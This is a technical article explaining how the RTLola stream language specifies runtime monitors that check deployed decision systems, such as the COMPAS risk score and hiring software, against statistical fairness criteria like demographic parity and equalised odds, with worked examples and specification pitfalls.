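# Monitoring the Fairness of Deployed Decision Systems with RTLola

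## What a fairness monitor watches and what it compares

Courts, banks, employers and universities use software to score people on, for example, how likely they are to re-offend, whether they will repay a loan, or whether they should get a place. Some of these systems treat one social group worse than another, and the people in charge tend to find out only when somebody reviews years of old decisions. A fairness monitor is a small program meant to detect such treatment sooner. It runs alongside the decision system, reads each decision as it happens, keeps counts for each group, and raises an alarm when the groups' results differ too much.

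RTLola, developed at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, is a language for describing such monitors. A user writes the condition that must hold, and a tool turns it into a running monitor. One early use was monitoring unmanned aircraft. Later, in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used RTLola to check the fairness of hiring systems, university admissions and a risk score for criminal defendants.

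### One log, row by row

The risk score is the easiest example. Baumeister and colleagues illustrate it with a log of four events, a simplified version of what COMPAS would produce. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts re-offending.

| Date | Event | Person | Group | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2013 | screening | 0 | A | HIGH |
| 2 January 2013 | screening | 1 | B | LOW |
| 3 January 2013 | re-offence | 1 | – | – |
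| 3 January 2013 | screening | 2 | B | HIGH |

After the first row, the groups can't be compared because group B is still empty. After the second, the gap between them is 100 percentage points, the largest possible, because the tool has given a HIGH score to the only person in group A and not to the only person in group B.

The third row records an outcome. Person 1, whom the tool rated LOW, has re-offended, so we can now check whether that score was right. The tool missed the only known re-offender in group B, but group A has no known re-offenders to compare with. The fourth row then raises group B's share of HIGH scores from zero to a half, which reduces the gap between the groups to 50 percentage points.

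The tool gave person 0 a HIGH score, and by 3 January this defendant has not re-offended. The score may turn out to be a false alarm, but no row in the log will record that. COMPAS predicts re-offending within two years, so the monitor has to wait two years before it can count person 0 as someone who did not re-offend.

### The four criteria

Demographic parity looks at decisions alone. It holds when the share of people who get the favourable decision differs between groups by no more than a threshold ε, the largest gap that raises no alarm:

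|P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| ≤ ε

Here P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that a person in group A receives a favourable decision. In the risk-score log, the favourable decision is a LOW score. Comparing HIGH scores gives the same gap, because the LOW and HIGH shares in each group add up to one.

A monitor can check demographic parity without knowing what people went on to do. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026), many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason. But demographic parity puts no condition on who within each group gets the favourable decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the example of an organisation that satisfies demographic parity while deliberately picking unqualified members of a group, so that it has an excuse to turn the group away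 later.

It can also fail where nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a university with two departments. One admits 20% of its applicants and the other 60%, regardless of sex. If 80 of the women try the hard department and 80 of the men try the easy one, then 28 women and 52 men get in. Conditional statistical parity deals with this by comparing only people who share some legitimate factor L, such as the department:

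|P(D = 1 | L = 1, G = A) − P(D = 1 | L = 1, G = B)| ≤ ε

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of prior convictions as an example of a legitimate factor for defendants. Whoever writes the specification has to decide in advance which factors are legitimate, because the formula does not determine them.

Equalised odds brings in the outcome. Write Ŷ = 1 for a HIGH score and Y = 1 for a person who did re-offend. The true positive rate is the share of HIGH scores among people who re-offended, and the false positive rate is the share of HIGH scores among people who did not. Equalised odds requires both rates to be close across groups:

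|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)| ≤ ε

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)| ≤ ε

The idea comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which required exact equality. The threshold relaxes that requirement for practical use. Their main argument for the criterion was that a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. Such a predictor fails demographic parity whenever the groups differ in outcomes.

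Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which compares only people with the good outcome. For a lender, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Y = 1 stands for repaying in the lender's formula, so equal opportunity is equality of true positive rates. For a risk score where Y = 1 stands for re-offending, the good outcome is not re-offending and the good prediction is LOW, so equal opportunity is equality of false positive rates. Anyone who copies the lender's formula into a specification for such a score will compare people who re-offended instead of people who did not. Slips of this kind are easy to make. Baumeister and colleagues at one point give the name "FPR part" to a formula about people who re-offended, which concerns the true positive rate.

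### Twenty people

Take twenty invented defendants, ten in each group, long enough after their screening that all the outcomes are in.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offended, score HIGH | 2 | 4 |
| Re-offended, score LOW | 1 | 2 |
| Did not re-offend, score HIGH | 3 | 1 |
| Did not re-offend, score LOW | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The first measure, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that got a LOW score. Five of ten people in group A did (1 + 4), as did five of ten in group B (2 + 3), so the gap is zero.

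The true positive rate covers only re-offenders. The tool scored two of Group A's three re-offenders HIGH, and four of Group B's six. Both rates are two thirds, so the gap is again zero.

The system fails equalised odds because its false positive rates differ too much between the groups. In group A, three of the seven people who did not reoffend had a HIGH score (43%), compared with one of four in group B (25%). The gap of 0.18 exceeds ε = 0.1, the value that Baumeister and colleagues used for COMPAS. The system also fails equal opportunity if the specification defines it correctly for a risk score, but it would pass with the lender's formula.

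The numbers in the table are rigged, but the conflict isn't an accident of rigging. The two groups have different base rates: 30% of group A re-offended and 60% of group B. In any group, the share of HIGH scores breaks down like this, with p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

share of HIGH scores = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Now demand the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups, and equal shares of HIGH scores as well. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

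(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the latter case the tool is as likely to give a HIGH score to someone who won't re-offend as to someone who will, which makes it useless. This is the central theorem of Bargh and colleagues, and they work it through for an imaginary bank. Of its younger mortgage applicants 10% would repay on time, against 33% of the more established ones. A classifier with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups preselects 34% of the young and 43% of the established. Force both shares down to 30% while holding the TPR at 70%, and the false positive rates come apart, at 26% for the young and 10% for the established.

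The theorem is about exact equality, so it is less restrictive when a monitor allows differences up to a threshold. The nine-point gap between 34% and 43% is within a threshold of ε = 0.1, so that classifier would pass the monitor's checks for both criteria. It would fail one of them if the base rates were further apart or the classifier were more accurate.

### Checking one run instead of proving something about all of them

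Monitoring of this kind is a form of runtime verification, which checks only whether a system's current execution satisfies some property. The older, related field of static verification uses a description of the system to try to prove that every possible execution satisfies the property, which would be a much stronger result.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) proves demographic parity for small neural networks, but the proof requires the network itself and a probability distribution that describes the people it will assess. The algorithm divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and computes limits on the network's output in each one. When the decision is the same throughout a box, the algorithm uses the box's probability to update a lower or upper bound on the favourable rate. It keeps dividing the undecided boxes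 until the bounds are tight enough to prove or refute parity. The result is certain, which no monitor can match.

The other reason is that verification scales poorly. The general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. On a new benchmark built from income data, with networks that take between one and eight inputs, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues solved seven of eight instances within an hour on a desktop computer, a large improvement on earlier tools. By comparison, Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that COMPAS draws on more than 100 factors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still finds a large gap between the neural networks that can be fully verified and the ones in use, except where engineers keep networks small on purpose, as in avionics. Some verifiers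 scale better by using sampling, but their results are not certain, and they still need a model of the population to sample from.

That population model seems to be the deeper problem, because faster computers don't fix it. A proof holds for the applicants the analyst assumed. If the real applicants differ, or change their behaviour once they learn how the system works, the proof doesn't cover them. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, cite the unpredictability of human behaviour as one reason for checking fairness while the system runs.

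A monitor needs neither the network nor the population model, because the formulas above refer to the decision, the group, the outcome and perhaps a legitimate factor, but not to the system's inputs, weights or code. The monitor can therefore treat the system as a black box. Anyone with access to the log can run it, including an outside watchdog to whom the vendor would not show the model.

Hardt and colleagues showed that two systems can work in quite different ways, one intuitively fairer than the other, and still produce identical statistics of prediction, group and outcome. No test that uses only those statistics can tell the systems apart. An alarm from a black-box monitor therefore shows that a gap exists, but not what caused it. The log must also include each person's group. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, so somebody has to add that column from another source.

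### Why the monitor has to estimate

Most properties that people monitor can be violated by a single event. If a drone must stay below 120 metres, the monitor can report a violation at the first reading of 121. Fairness criteria can be violated only by rates over many rows in the log of defendants. No row is unfair by itself, since a HIGH score for someone who never re-offends is an ordinary mistake, and every predictor makes some. A fairness monitor therefore has to count rows to compute the rates. Traditional runtime monitors are finite automata, which remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in, and Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that such machines cannot check statistical properties.

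Counting is easy. What the counts are evidence of is harder, and Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, separate the two with a model in which every decision is the toss of a coin. The share of heads so far is a plain fact. A monitor can keep it in a single stored number R, and after toss number t, with result x (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the update is

new R = (x + (t − 1) × old R) / t

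The bias of the coin is another matter, because nobody observes it. The monitor has to infer it from the tosses.

The same goes for the twenty defendants. Three of the seven people in group A had a false alarm, which is exact for those seven but only a rough guess at how the tool treats group A as a whole. In group B, one different score would have moved the false positive rate from 25% to either zero or 50%.

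Chance alone produces sizeable gaps in samples like this. A tool that assigned HIGH or LOW by flipping a fair coin could not favour either group. Yet with ten people in each group, the gap in HIGH scores would exceed 0.1 about half the time. With a hundred in each group, it would exceed 0.1 about one time in seven, and with a thousand, less than once in 100,000. A monitor that compared the raw gap with ε after every event would flag this tool as unfair almost at once.

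The monitor can only estimate its rates, and the better methods attach an error bound that tightens as events accumulate. Estimation is possible because one execution of a scoring tool contains many separate screenings. Baumeister and colleagues treat each defendant's events as one sample, assuming that one screening doesn't affect another.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, reduces the demographic parity check to a single line that looks almost like the formula. Before users can trust that line, they have to learn the language, decide what counts as one case and which criterion fits, write the specification and set its parameters. They then have to work out what an alarm proves, how to run the monitor on live data, what to do when it goes off, and whether an offline audit, a one-time examination of collected records, would have served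 as well.

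## The RTLola language: streams, windows, instances and triggers

An RTLola specification is a list of equations, with no loops and no instructions to store or delete data. A tool works out from the equations alone what the monitor has to compute, when to compute it, and how much past data to keep.

Suppose a company wants to monitor software that decides which applicants to hire. The software sends the monitor one event per decision, containing the applicant's group and the verdict. A first specification might look like this:

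```
input group : String
input hired : Bool

output offer := if hired then 1.0 else 0.0
output total := total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0.0) + offer
output n @hired := n.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0.0) + 1.0
output rate := total / n

trigger n >= 5.0 && rate < 0.5 "Fewer than half of applicants hired"
```

The first two lines declare input streams. A stream is a sequence of values over time, and the values of an input stream come from the monitored system. The word after the colon gives the type, which is text for `group` and true or false for `hired`.

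Output streams are sequences that the monitor computes from other streams, using the expression after `:=`. Here `offer` turns each verdict into a number, and `total` adds that number to its own previous value, which `offset(by: -1)` fetches. The first event has no predecessor, so `defaults(to: 0.0)` supplies a starting value. The stream `n` counts decisions. Its expression uses no input, so the writer has to specify its timing explicitly. The annotation `@hired` gives `n` a new value whenever `hired` gets one.

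The last line is a trigger, a true-or-false output stream that raises an alarm when it becomes true. If the first five verdicts are yes, no, yes, no, no, then `total` is 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and `rate` is 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4. The rate first drops below 0.5 at the fifth event, when `n` reaches 5, so the monitor raises the alarm then.

Published specifications use either `last(or: 0.0)` or `offset(by: -1, or: 0.0)` to get the previous value with a default, and either `=` or `==` to test equality.

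### When an output is correct

A programmer would normally explain code like this by describing what the computer does first, second and third. RTLola's definition works differently. It treats the specification as a set of conditions and asks whether a proposed set of output streams meets them. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, give a simplified version for the case where all inputs arrive together. Take output streams s₁ to sₙ, defined by expressions e₁ to eₙ, and fix the input values. A choice of output values σ₁ to σₙ is an evaluation model if

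σᵢ(j) = val(eᵢ)(j) for every output stream i and every position j

Here val(e)(j) is the value of expression e at position j. A constant has the same value everywhere. A stream's name stands for its value at j. A sum, comparison or other function is applied to the values of its parts at j. An offset of −k with default d stands for the value at position j − k if that position exists, and for d otherwise.

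The values 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 for `total` pass this test. If the third value were 3, the equation would fail there, because the previous value plus the current `offer` is 2. The order of the lines in the file doesn't affect the result, so a writer can put the trigger at the top.

A specification is well-defined if every possible input has exactly one evaluation model, so that the monitor has exactly one correct output. Otherwise, some input has either no model or more than one. In *Striver*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez illustrate the first case with the equation `a := not a`, which no value satisfies. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) illustrates the second with `o = o`, which every sequence of values satisfies, so the specification doesn't determine which one the monitor should output.

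Well-definedness is hard to check directly, and for sufficiently expressive data types it is undecidable, meaning that no program can decide it correctly for every specification. RTLola's tools therefore check a simpler condition, using a dependency graph in which each stream is a node. An arrow leads from each stream to every stream its expression refers to. The arrow's weight is the offset, which is 0 for the current value and −1 for the previous one. In the hiring example, `rate` has arrows of weight 0 to `total` and `n`, `total` has an arrow of weight 0 to `offer`, and `total` and `n` each have an arrow of weight −1 to themselves.

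A specification is well-formed if no cycle in the graph has a total weight of zero. The loops on `total` and `n` each have weight −1, which is harmless because the monitor has already computed the previous value when it computes the current one. The pair `a := b` and `b := a` forms a cycle of weight 0, so the tool rejects it. Every well-formed specification is well-defined, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, `x := 0 * x` has exactly one solution over the whole numbers, but the tool still rejects it. This matters little in practice because such equations aren't useful.

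The graph also determines the order of evaluation. Within one event, the monitor has to compute `offer` before `total`, `total` and `n` before `rate`, and all of them before the trigger.

The arrows also determine how much memory the monitor needs. If the furthest back anything reads a stream is offset −1, the monitor has to keep one past value of that stream. It therefore stores one past value each of `total` and `n`, and none of the other streams, however many people apply. The tutorial counts only past values, while Finkbeiner, Kohn and Schledjewski (2023), in *Leveraging Static Analysis*, also count the current one, so an offset of −2 requires two values by the tutorial's count and three by theirs.

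Finkbeiner and his co-authors built a browser-based editor, the RTLola Playground, that draws the dependency graph and colours it by memory use. In one of their examples, the colouring helps catch a typo, `offset(by: -11)` instead of `offset(by: -1)`. The specification is still legal and its types are unchanged, so no check fails, but the stream's memory bound jumps and its node changes colour.

### A 30-day window

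The stream `rate` covers the company's whole history. If a new version of the software goes live after 10,000 decisions, the old decisions will swamp the new ones for a long time. A sliding window, which aggregates only the values from the last stretch of real time, deals with this:

```
output rate_30d @1d :=
  offer.aggregate(over: 30d, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
```

The average of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so `rate_30d` is the hiring rate over the last 30 days. The default applies when the window is empty. Until the first 30 days have passed, `over` averages whatever has arrived, while `over_exactly: 30d` returns the default.

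The annotation `@1d` makes this a periodic stream, which the monitor computes once a day even if no new input has arrived. All the earlier output streams are event-based, so the monitor computes them when new input arrives.

Windows belong in periodic streams because this limits the memory they need. The number of applicants in 30 days has no upper limit, so a monitor that stored each verdict would need unlimited space. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with buckets. Since the monitor reads the window only once a day, the time of a decision within the day makes no difference. The monitor can keep 30 buckets, one per day, each holding a sum and a count. A hire adds (1, 1) to today's bucket and a rejection adds (0, 1). At the end of the day, the monitor adds the 30 pairs together, divides the total sum by the total count,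 discards the oldest bucket and opens an empty one. The result is exact, and the buckets hold only 60 numbers regardless of how many people apply.

The method works for any aggregate that the monitor can compute by combining partial results of fixed size. Such aggregates include sums, counts, averages, minima and maxima, but not exact medians.

### Reading a stream that runs on another clock

When a specification combines two kinds of timing, an expression may refer to a value that doesn't exist at that moment. RTLola has four ways of reading a stream, which differ in how they handle a missing value.

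| Access | Written | What it returns | Does it tie the reader's timing to the stream? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | `x` | the value computed at this very moment | yes |
| Offset | `x.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: d)` | the previous value, or d | yes |
| Hold | `x.hold(or: d)` | the latest value, however old, or d | no |
| Window | `x.aggregate(over: 30d, using: avg)` | an aggregate over the last 30 days | no |

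Suppose the company wants to compare each verdict with the monthly rate, and somebody adds this line:

```
output surprise := offer - rate_30d
```

The tool rejects it. The stream `offer` has a value only when a decision arrives, and `rate_30d` has one only at the end of the day. An expression that reads both synchronously would need a decision to arrive at exactly that instant. The repair is to ask for the latest monthly rate instead of a simultaneous one:

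```
output surprise := offer - rate_30d.hold(or: 0.0)
```

Now the monitor computes `surprise` at every decision, using the rate from the end of the previous day.

A type checker catches this error. Every RTLola stream has a value type and a pacing type. The value type is an ordinary data type, such as text or number. The pacing type describes when the stream has values, and the checker usually infers it. A synchronous read is legal only if the stream being read is certain to have a value at the time of every read. For event-based streams, any event that activates the reading stream must also activate the stream it reads. For periodic streams, the reading stream's period must be a whole multiple of the other's, so a weekly stream can read a daily one but not the reverse. (One sentence in the tutorial reverses this rule; the 2019 and 2023 papers state it correctly.) Event-based and periodic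 streams can never read each other synchronously.

A rejected specification at least tells the writer where to look. Some timing mistakes pass the checker. In the COMPAS log, a re-offence row has no entry in the group column. Someone who wants to find re-offenders in group A might write:

```
output reoffended_a := event == "RECIDIVISM" && group == "A"
```

The expression reads two inputs synchronously, so the checker infers that the stream has a value only when both arrive together. In *Automatic Optimizations for Stream-based Monitoring Languages* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020), the checker makes the same inference for a trigger that depends on an aircraft's altitude and latitude. In the COMPAS log, both inputs arrive together only on screening rows, where the event is never a re-offence. The stream is legal and runs without error, but it is always false, so a monitor built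 on it would report a perfectly fair system.

Reading `group` with `hold` would make the stream react to re-offences, but `hold` would return the group of the most recently screened defendant, who may not be the one who re-offended. To connect a re-offence with the right defendant, the monitor needs separate memory for each defendant.

### One instance per group

A parameterised stream is a template from which the monitor makes a separate copy, called an instance, for each value of a parameter. The parameter can be a defendant, an applicant or, as in the finished hiring example, a group:

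```
input group : String
input hired : Bool

output offer(g)
  spawn with group
  eval when group == g with if hired then 1.0 else 0.0

output rate(g)
  spawn with group
  eval @Global(1d)
    with offer(g).aggregate(over: 30d, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)

output highest @1d :=
  rate.aggregate(over_instances: all, using: max).defaults(to: 0.0)
output lowest @1d :=
  rate.aggregate(over_instances: all, using: min).defaults(to: 0.0)

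trigger highest - lowest > 0.1 "Hiring rates too far apart"
```

Three clauses control an instance. The `spawn` clause creates an instance whenever `group` contains a value that doesn't have one yet, and sets `g` to that value. The `eval` clause computes the instance's values. Its `with` part is the expression to compute, and its `when` part is a filter, which here lets through only decisions about the instance's own group. A `close` clause would delete the instance, but this example has none, so the instance exists as long as the monitor runs. The short form with `:=` defines a stream that always exists and has no filter.

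The streams `highest` and `lowest` aggregate over instances instead of over time. They return the largest and smallest of the groups' most recent `rate` values. If these two values are within 0.1 of each other, the rates of any two groups are too, so the trigger checks demographic parity for any number of groups.

This example runs the monitor on eight decisions. The monitor starts at midnight before day 1, and the rates shown are the ones it computes at midnight at the end of each day.

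| Day | `group` | `hired` | `rate(A)` | `rate(B)` | Gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | no |
| 4 | B | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 10 | B | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| 13 | A | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | no |
| 21 | B | no | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | yes |
| 27 | A | yes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | yes |
| 34 | B | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | yes |
| 39 | A | no | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | yes |

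On day 1 the first event creates `offer(A)` and `rate(A)`, and `offer(A)` gets the value 1. At midnight `rate(A)` is 1. It is the only instance, so it is both the highest and the lowest rate, and the gap is zero. Group B enters the comparison on day 4, when its first member applies. If nobody from a group ever applies, that group never gets an instance, so this monitor can't detect that a company has discouraged a whole group from applying.

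The row for day 34 shows the effect of the moving window. `rate(A)` fell from 0.67 to 0.50 between days 27 and 34, even though nobody from group A applied, because the hire on day 1 left the window at midnight on day 31.

Eight decisions are far too few to judge the software by, and the alarms in the table are mostly noise. The monitor also raises more alarms than the table shows, because it checks the trigger every midnight. The gap that opened on day 4 causes nine alarms before it closes on day 13.

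The monitor creates a separate instance for each distinct group label in the data. If one office records "F" and another "female", the monitor treats them as two groups, and the trigger compares them like any other pair. RTLola does not prevent this, so someone has to clean the labels first.

Baumeister and colleagues have since added probability operators that replace much of this bookkeeping. Readers still need to know the longer form to follow the earlier specifications and to understand what the operators compute.

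### When the system goes silent

Suppose the hiring software breaks down after day 39 and sends nothing more. The monitor keeps evaluating the periodic streams, so the gap changes as old decisions drop out of the window, even though no new evidence arrives. The gap reaches 1.00 on day 57, when each group has one decision left, a rejection in group A and a hire in group B. On day 64 the hire leaves the window. Group B's window is now empty, so `rate(B)` takes its default of 0.0, and `rate(A)` is also 0.0. The gap is therefore zero and the alarms stop, which makes the broken software appear perfectly fair.

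The default causes this, because a hiring rate of zero can mean either that the software rejected everyone in a group or that nobody in the group applied. The same default would produce a false alarm if many people applied from one group and nobody applied from the other. One fix is to add a `when` condition to `rate`, so that an instance computes a value only if its window contains at least one decision, and to aggregate with `over_instances: fresh`, which includes only instances that have just produced a value.

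To detect the breakdown itself, the company can add a trigger that counts decisions:

```
trigger @1d hired.aggregate(over: 14d, using: count) == 0
  "No decisions for two weeks"
```

In the example, the alarm goes off at midnight on day 53. Only a periodic stream can do this, because the monitor computes event-based streams when an event arrives, so an event-based check for missing events would not run while events were missing. RTLola's aviation users met this problem early. The 2020 paper by Baumeister and colleagues includes a specification that counts a drone's satellite navigation readings once a second and raises an alarm if fewer than ten have arrived in the last two seconds.

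Testing a specification on old records can miss alarms that fall due after the last event. RTLola can run online, next to the live system, or offline, on a log. Offline, the monitor takes the time from the log. When it reads an event, it first computes every periodic value that fell due since the previous event, and then processes the event. Baumeister and colleagues describe this order for their hardware version. The clock stops after the last row. Replaying the table above as a recorded file would therefore not even produce the alarm for day 39, because no later event moves the clock past midnight, and the two-week trigger would never go off.

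### What instances cost

A tool could calculate a fixed memory bound for the first hiring specification before the monitor ran. Parameterised streams have no such bound, because the number of instances, and therefore the memory they need, depends on the data.

With one instance per group this hardly matters, because there are few groups. One instance per person is another thing. Suppose the events also carry an applicant number `id`, and the company wants to keep each verdict in case a later event refers to it:

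```
output verdict(a)
  spawn with id
  eval when id == a with hired
  close @Local(90d)
```

Without the last line, a monitor that receives 1,000 applicants a day would accumulate 365,000 instances in the first year, and the number would keep growing. The last line closes each instance 90 days after its creation, so the total levels off at about 90,000. A surge of applications would still raise the total, so memory use has no guaranteed limit, but the specification's writer can predict it from the number of applicants. The COMPAS specifications close each defendant's instances after two years for the same reason.

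Closing an instance erases its history. If the same applicant number appears again on day 100, the monitor creates a new, empty instance, and a `hold` or an offset that reads it uses its default value at first. Closing the `rate` and `offer` instances of a rarely seen group would save space but lose that group's record, so the hiring example leaves them open.

Instances also make the timing checks harder. For ordinary streams, the checker can determine from the annotations alone when values exist, but with `spawn`, `when` and `close`, this depends on data that arrive at runtime. In *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn (2026) extend the checks to cover this case. They call a specification safe if every possible input has at least one evaluation model, and they prove that only synchronous reads can make a specification unsafe. Holds and offsets return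 a default when a value is missing, but a synchronous read has no default, so the monitor can't compute the result.

Their checker is a refinement type system. It starts from a set of time points, such as every full second, and narrows it with the conditions in the clauses, such as "when x > 5". A stream may read another synchronously only if the first stream's time points and lifetime lie within those of the second. The instance being read must also exist, and the checker accepts this only if both streams take their parameter from the same expression. In the hiring example, a stream that spawns with `group` could read `rate(g)`, but one that spawns with the hiring manager's group could not, because a manager may belong to a group from which nobody has applied.

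A stream can use a global clock, which starts with the monitor, or a local clock, which starts with the instance. Inside a stream that has a `spawn` clause, a plain `@1d` means a local clock. If the hiring example used it, `rate(A)` would update each day at the hour of group A's first application, and `rate(B)` at the hour of group B's. The aggregation over instances would still work, since it takes the latest values, but the trigger would compare rates from different times of day. The example therefore uses `@Global(1d)`.

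Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn open their paper with a specification that contains an error of this kind. It computes a drone's average distance to each nearby aircraft once a second, starting when the aircraft first appears. A trigger reads that average, also once a second, but starts only when the aircraft comes close. Because they start at different times, the two may never tick at the same moment. The new checker rejects the specification, even though it looks reasonable.

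Whether an RTLola specification is free of runtime errors is undecidable in general. RTLola expressions include arithmetic, and the paper derives from a classical result about arithmetic that no algorithm can always decide whether one condition implies another. The implementation is conservative and compares conditions by their form instead of their meaning. It can infer "a" from "a and b" but not i > 5 from i > 7, so it rejects a stream that runs when i > 7 and synchronously reads one that runs when i > 5, although the read is safe. A writer can avoid this by using the same condition in both places or reading with `hold`.

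The rule about cycles also changes, because an instance now has several expressions. A cycle may pass through a `close` clause, since deleting an instance doesn't affect the value it computes at that moment. Any other cycle must lie entirely within the `with` expressions of `eval` clauses and include a non-zero offset. A stream's filter therefore can't depend on the stream's own output.

The checks are fast, and the tool runs them only once, before monitoring starts. On a 2020 laptop, the type analysis took 0.69 milliseconds for a nine-line specification and 611 milliseconds for an 86-line one that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area. For artificial specifications built to be as hard as possible, the analysis finished within 18 seconds, even with 100 streams and 100 conditions joined in one expression. All six realistic specifications came from aerospace, but the original COMPAS specification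 has 30 lines, so its analysis time should fall well within the same range.

These checks test only whether the monitor can compute its equations, so a specification that compares the wrong rates or divides by the wrong count can still pass them.

### Lola and its relatives

RTLola builds on Lola, which D'Angelo and colleagues introduced in 2005. Lola already had input streams, output streams, offsets and the rule against zero-weight cycles. It was designed for synchronous systems, in which every input receives a value at every tick of one shared clock, as in a digital circuit. Most earlier monitoring languages came from temporal logic and gave a yes-or-no verdict, while Lola could also compute numbers, such as a hiring rate.

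Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced Lola 2.0 in 2016, adding parameterised streams for monitoring computer networks, where a monitor has to follow an unknown number of connections. RTLola dropped the shared clock and added real time, with periodic streams, `hold` and sliding windows. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* later fully formalised the combination of instances and real time, which the fairness specifications had already used. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) lists algorithmic fairness as an application area, alongside networks, aviation and cars.

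Lola could refer to future values and delay its answer until they arrived, but RTLola dropped this feature and could refer only to present and past values. This is awkward for a risk score, because "no re-offence within two years" is a statement about the future, and the writer has to rephrase it to look back from the end of the two years. *Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) restores future offsets. In its test on drone flights, a rule written with a future offset ran at most 13.5% slower than the same rule written to look back, with almost the same memory use. With future offsets, an alarm also carries the time of the event that caused it instead of the time at which the monitor could confirm it. For some specifications, though, the number of values waiting for an answer has no fixed limit.

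Two other languages cover similar ground. TeSSLa treats its streams as signals that keep their value until the next event, and it can schedule events for later, but it has no explicit offsets. Striver, by Gorostiaga and Sánchez, gives each stream two definitions, one for when it has a value and one for what the value is. Their example is a shop's stock, which changes whenever a sale or a delivery occurs:

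```
ticks stock := sale.ticks U arrival.ticks
```

A second equation adds deliveries to the previous stock and subtracts sales. Gorostiaga and Sánchez argue that Striver is general enough to serve as a low-level language into which tools could translate both TeSSLa and RTLola. They describe RTLola's output streams as purely periodic, which was true of the early version but no longer is.

RTLola's practical advantage for monitoring fairness is that it has built-in windows, holds and fixed clocks. Baumeister and colleagues, who wrote the first fairness specifications in RTLola, say that the general ideas could also carry over to TeSSLa or Striver.

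## Deciding what counts as one case and which criterion to check

Estimating a probability takes many samples, but a monitor has only one log. Somebody has to decide how to divide that log into cases, what to record about each one, and which rates to compare.

### Dividing the log into trials

Baumeister and colleagues divide the log with a dependence relation, which determines for any two events whether they belong together. For COMPAS, two events belong together if they refer to the same defendant:

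δ(e₁, e₂) holds if and only if id(e₁) = id(e₂)

The relation must be an equivalence relation, which means that every event belongs with itself, that if e₁ belongs with e₂ then e₂ belongs with e₁, and that if e₁ belongs with e₂ and e₂ with e₃, then e₁ belongs with e₃. It therefore splits the events into classes that don't overlap. Each class, sorted by time, is a trial, and the monitor treats the trials as independent samples.

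Indicator variables then reduce each trial to a few ones and zeros. COMPAS needs three:

- G = 1 if the trial contains a screening of a member of group A.
- Ŷ = 1 if the trial contains a screening with a HIGH score.
- Y = 1 if the trial contains a re-offence less than 730 days after a screening.

The four-row log from January 2013 contains three trials:

| Person | Events so far | G | Ŷ | Y on 3 January 2013 | Y is final by |
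|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | screening | 1 | 1 | open | 2 January 2015 |
| 1 | screening, re-offence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 January 2013 |
| 2 | screening | 0 | 1 | open | 3 January 2015 |

The re-offence row has no group and no score, but person 1's trial has both, because the screening is in the same class. Every rate in the fairness criteria is a ratio of two counts. The true positive rate in group B is the number of trials with G = 0, Ŷ = 1 and Y = 1, divided by the number with G = 0 and Y = 1, which is 0/1 here.

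For persons 0 and 2, Y is unknown until the two years are up. A specification that set Y to 0 in the meantime would count both as false alarms on the day of their screening, and might have to correct the count later.

In the formula of Baumeister and colleagues, the time of the re-offence minus the time of a screening must be less than 730 days. A re-offence before the screening gives a negative number, so it wrongly passes too. Suppose a court screens someone on day 0, the person re-offends on day 1,100, and the court screens them again on day 1,110. The formula gives Y = 1, although the person did not re-offend within two years after either screening. Requiring the difference to be at least zero fixes this.

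### When one case affects another

Independence is plausible for separate screenings. COMPAS can give any number of HIGH scores, so one defendant's score doesn't limit another's. The same is true of a company that has no fixed number of jobs and hires every applicant it likes.

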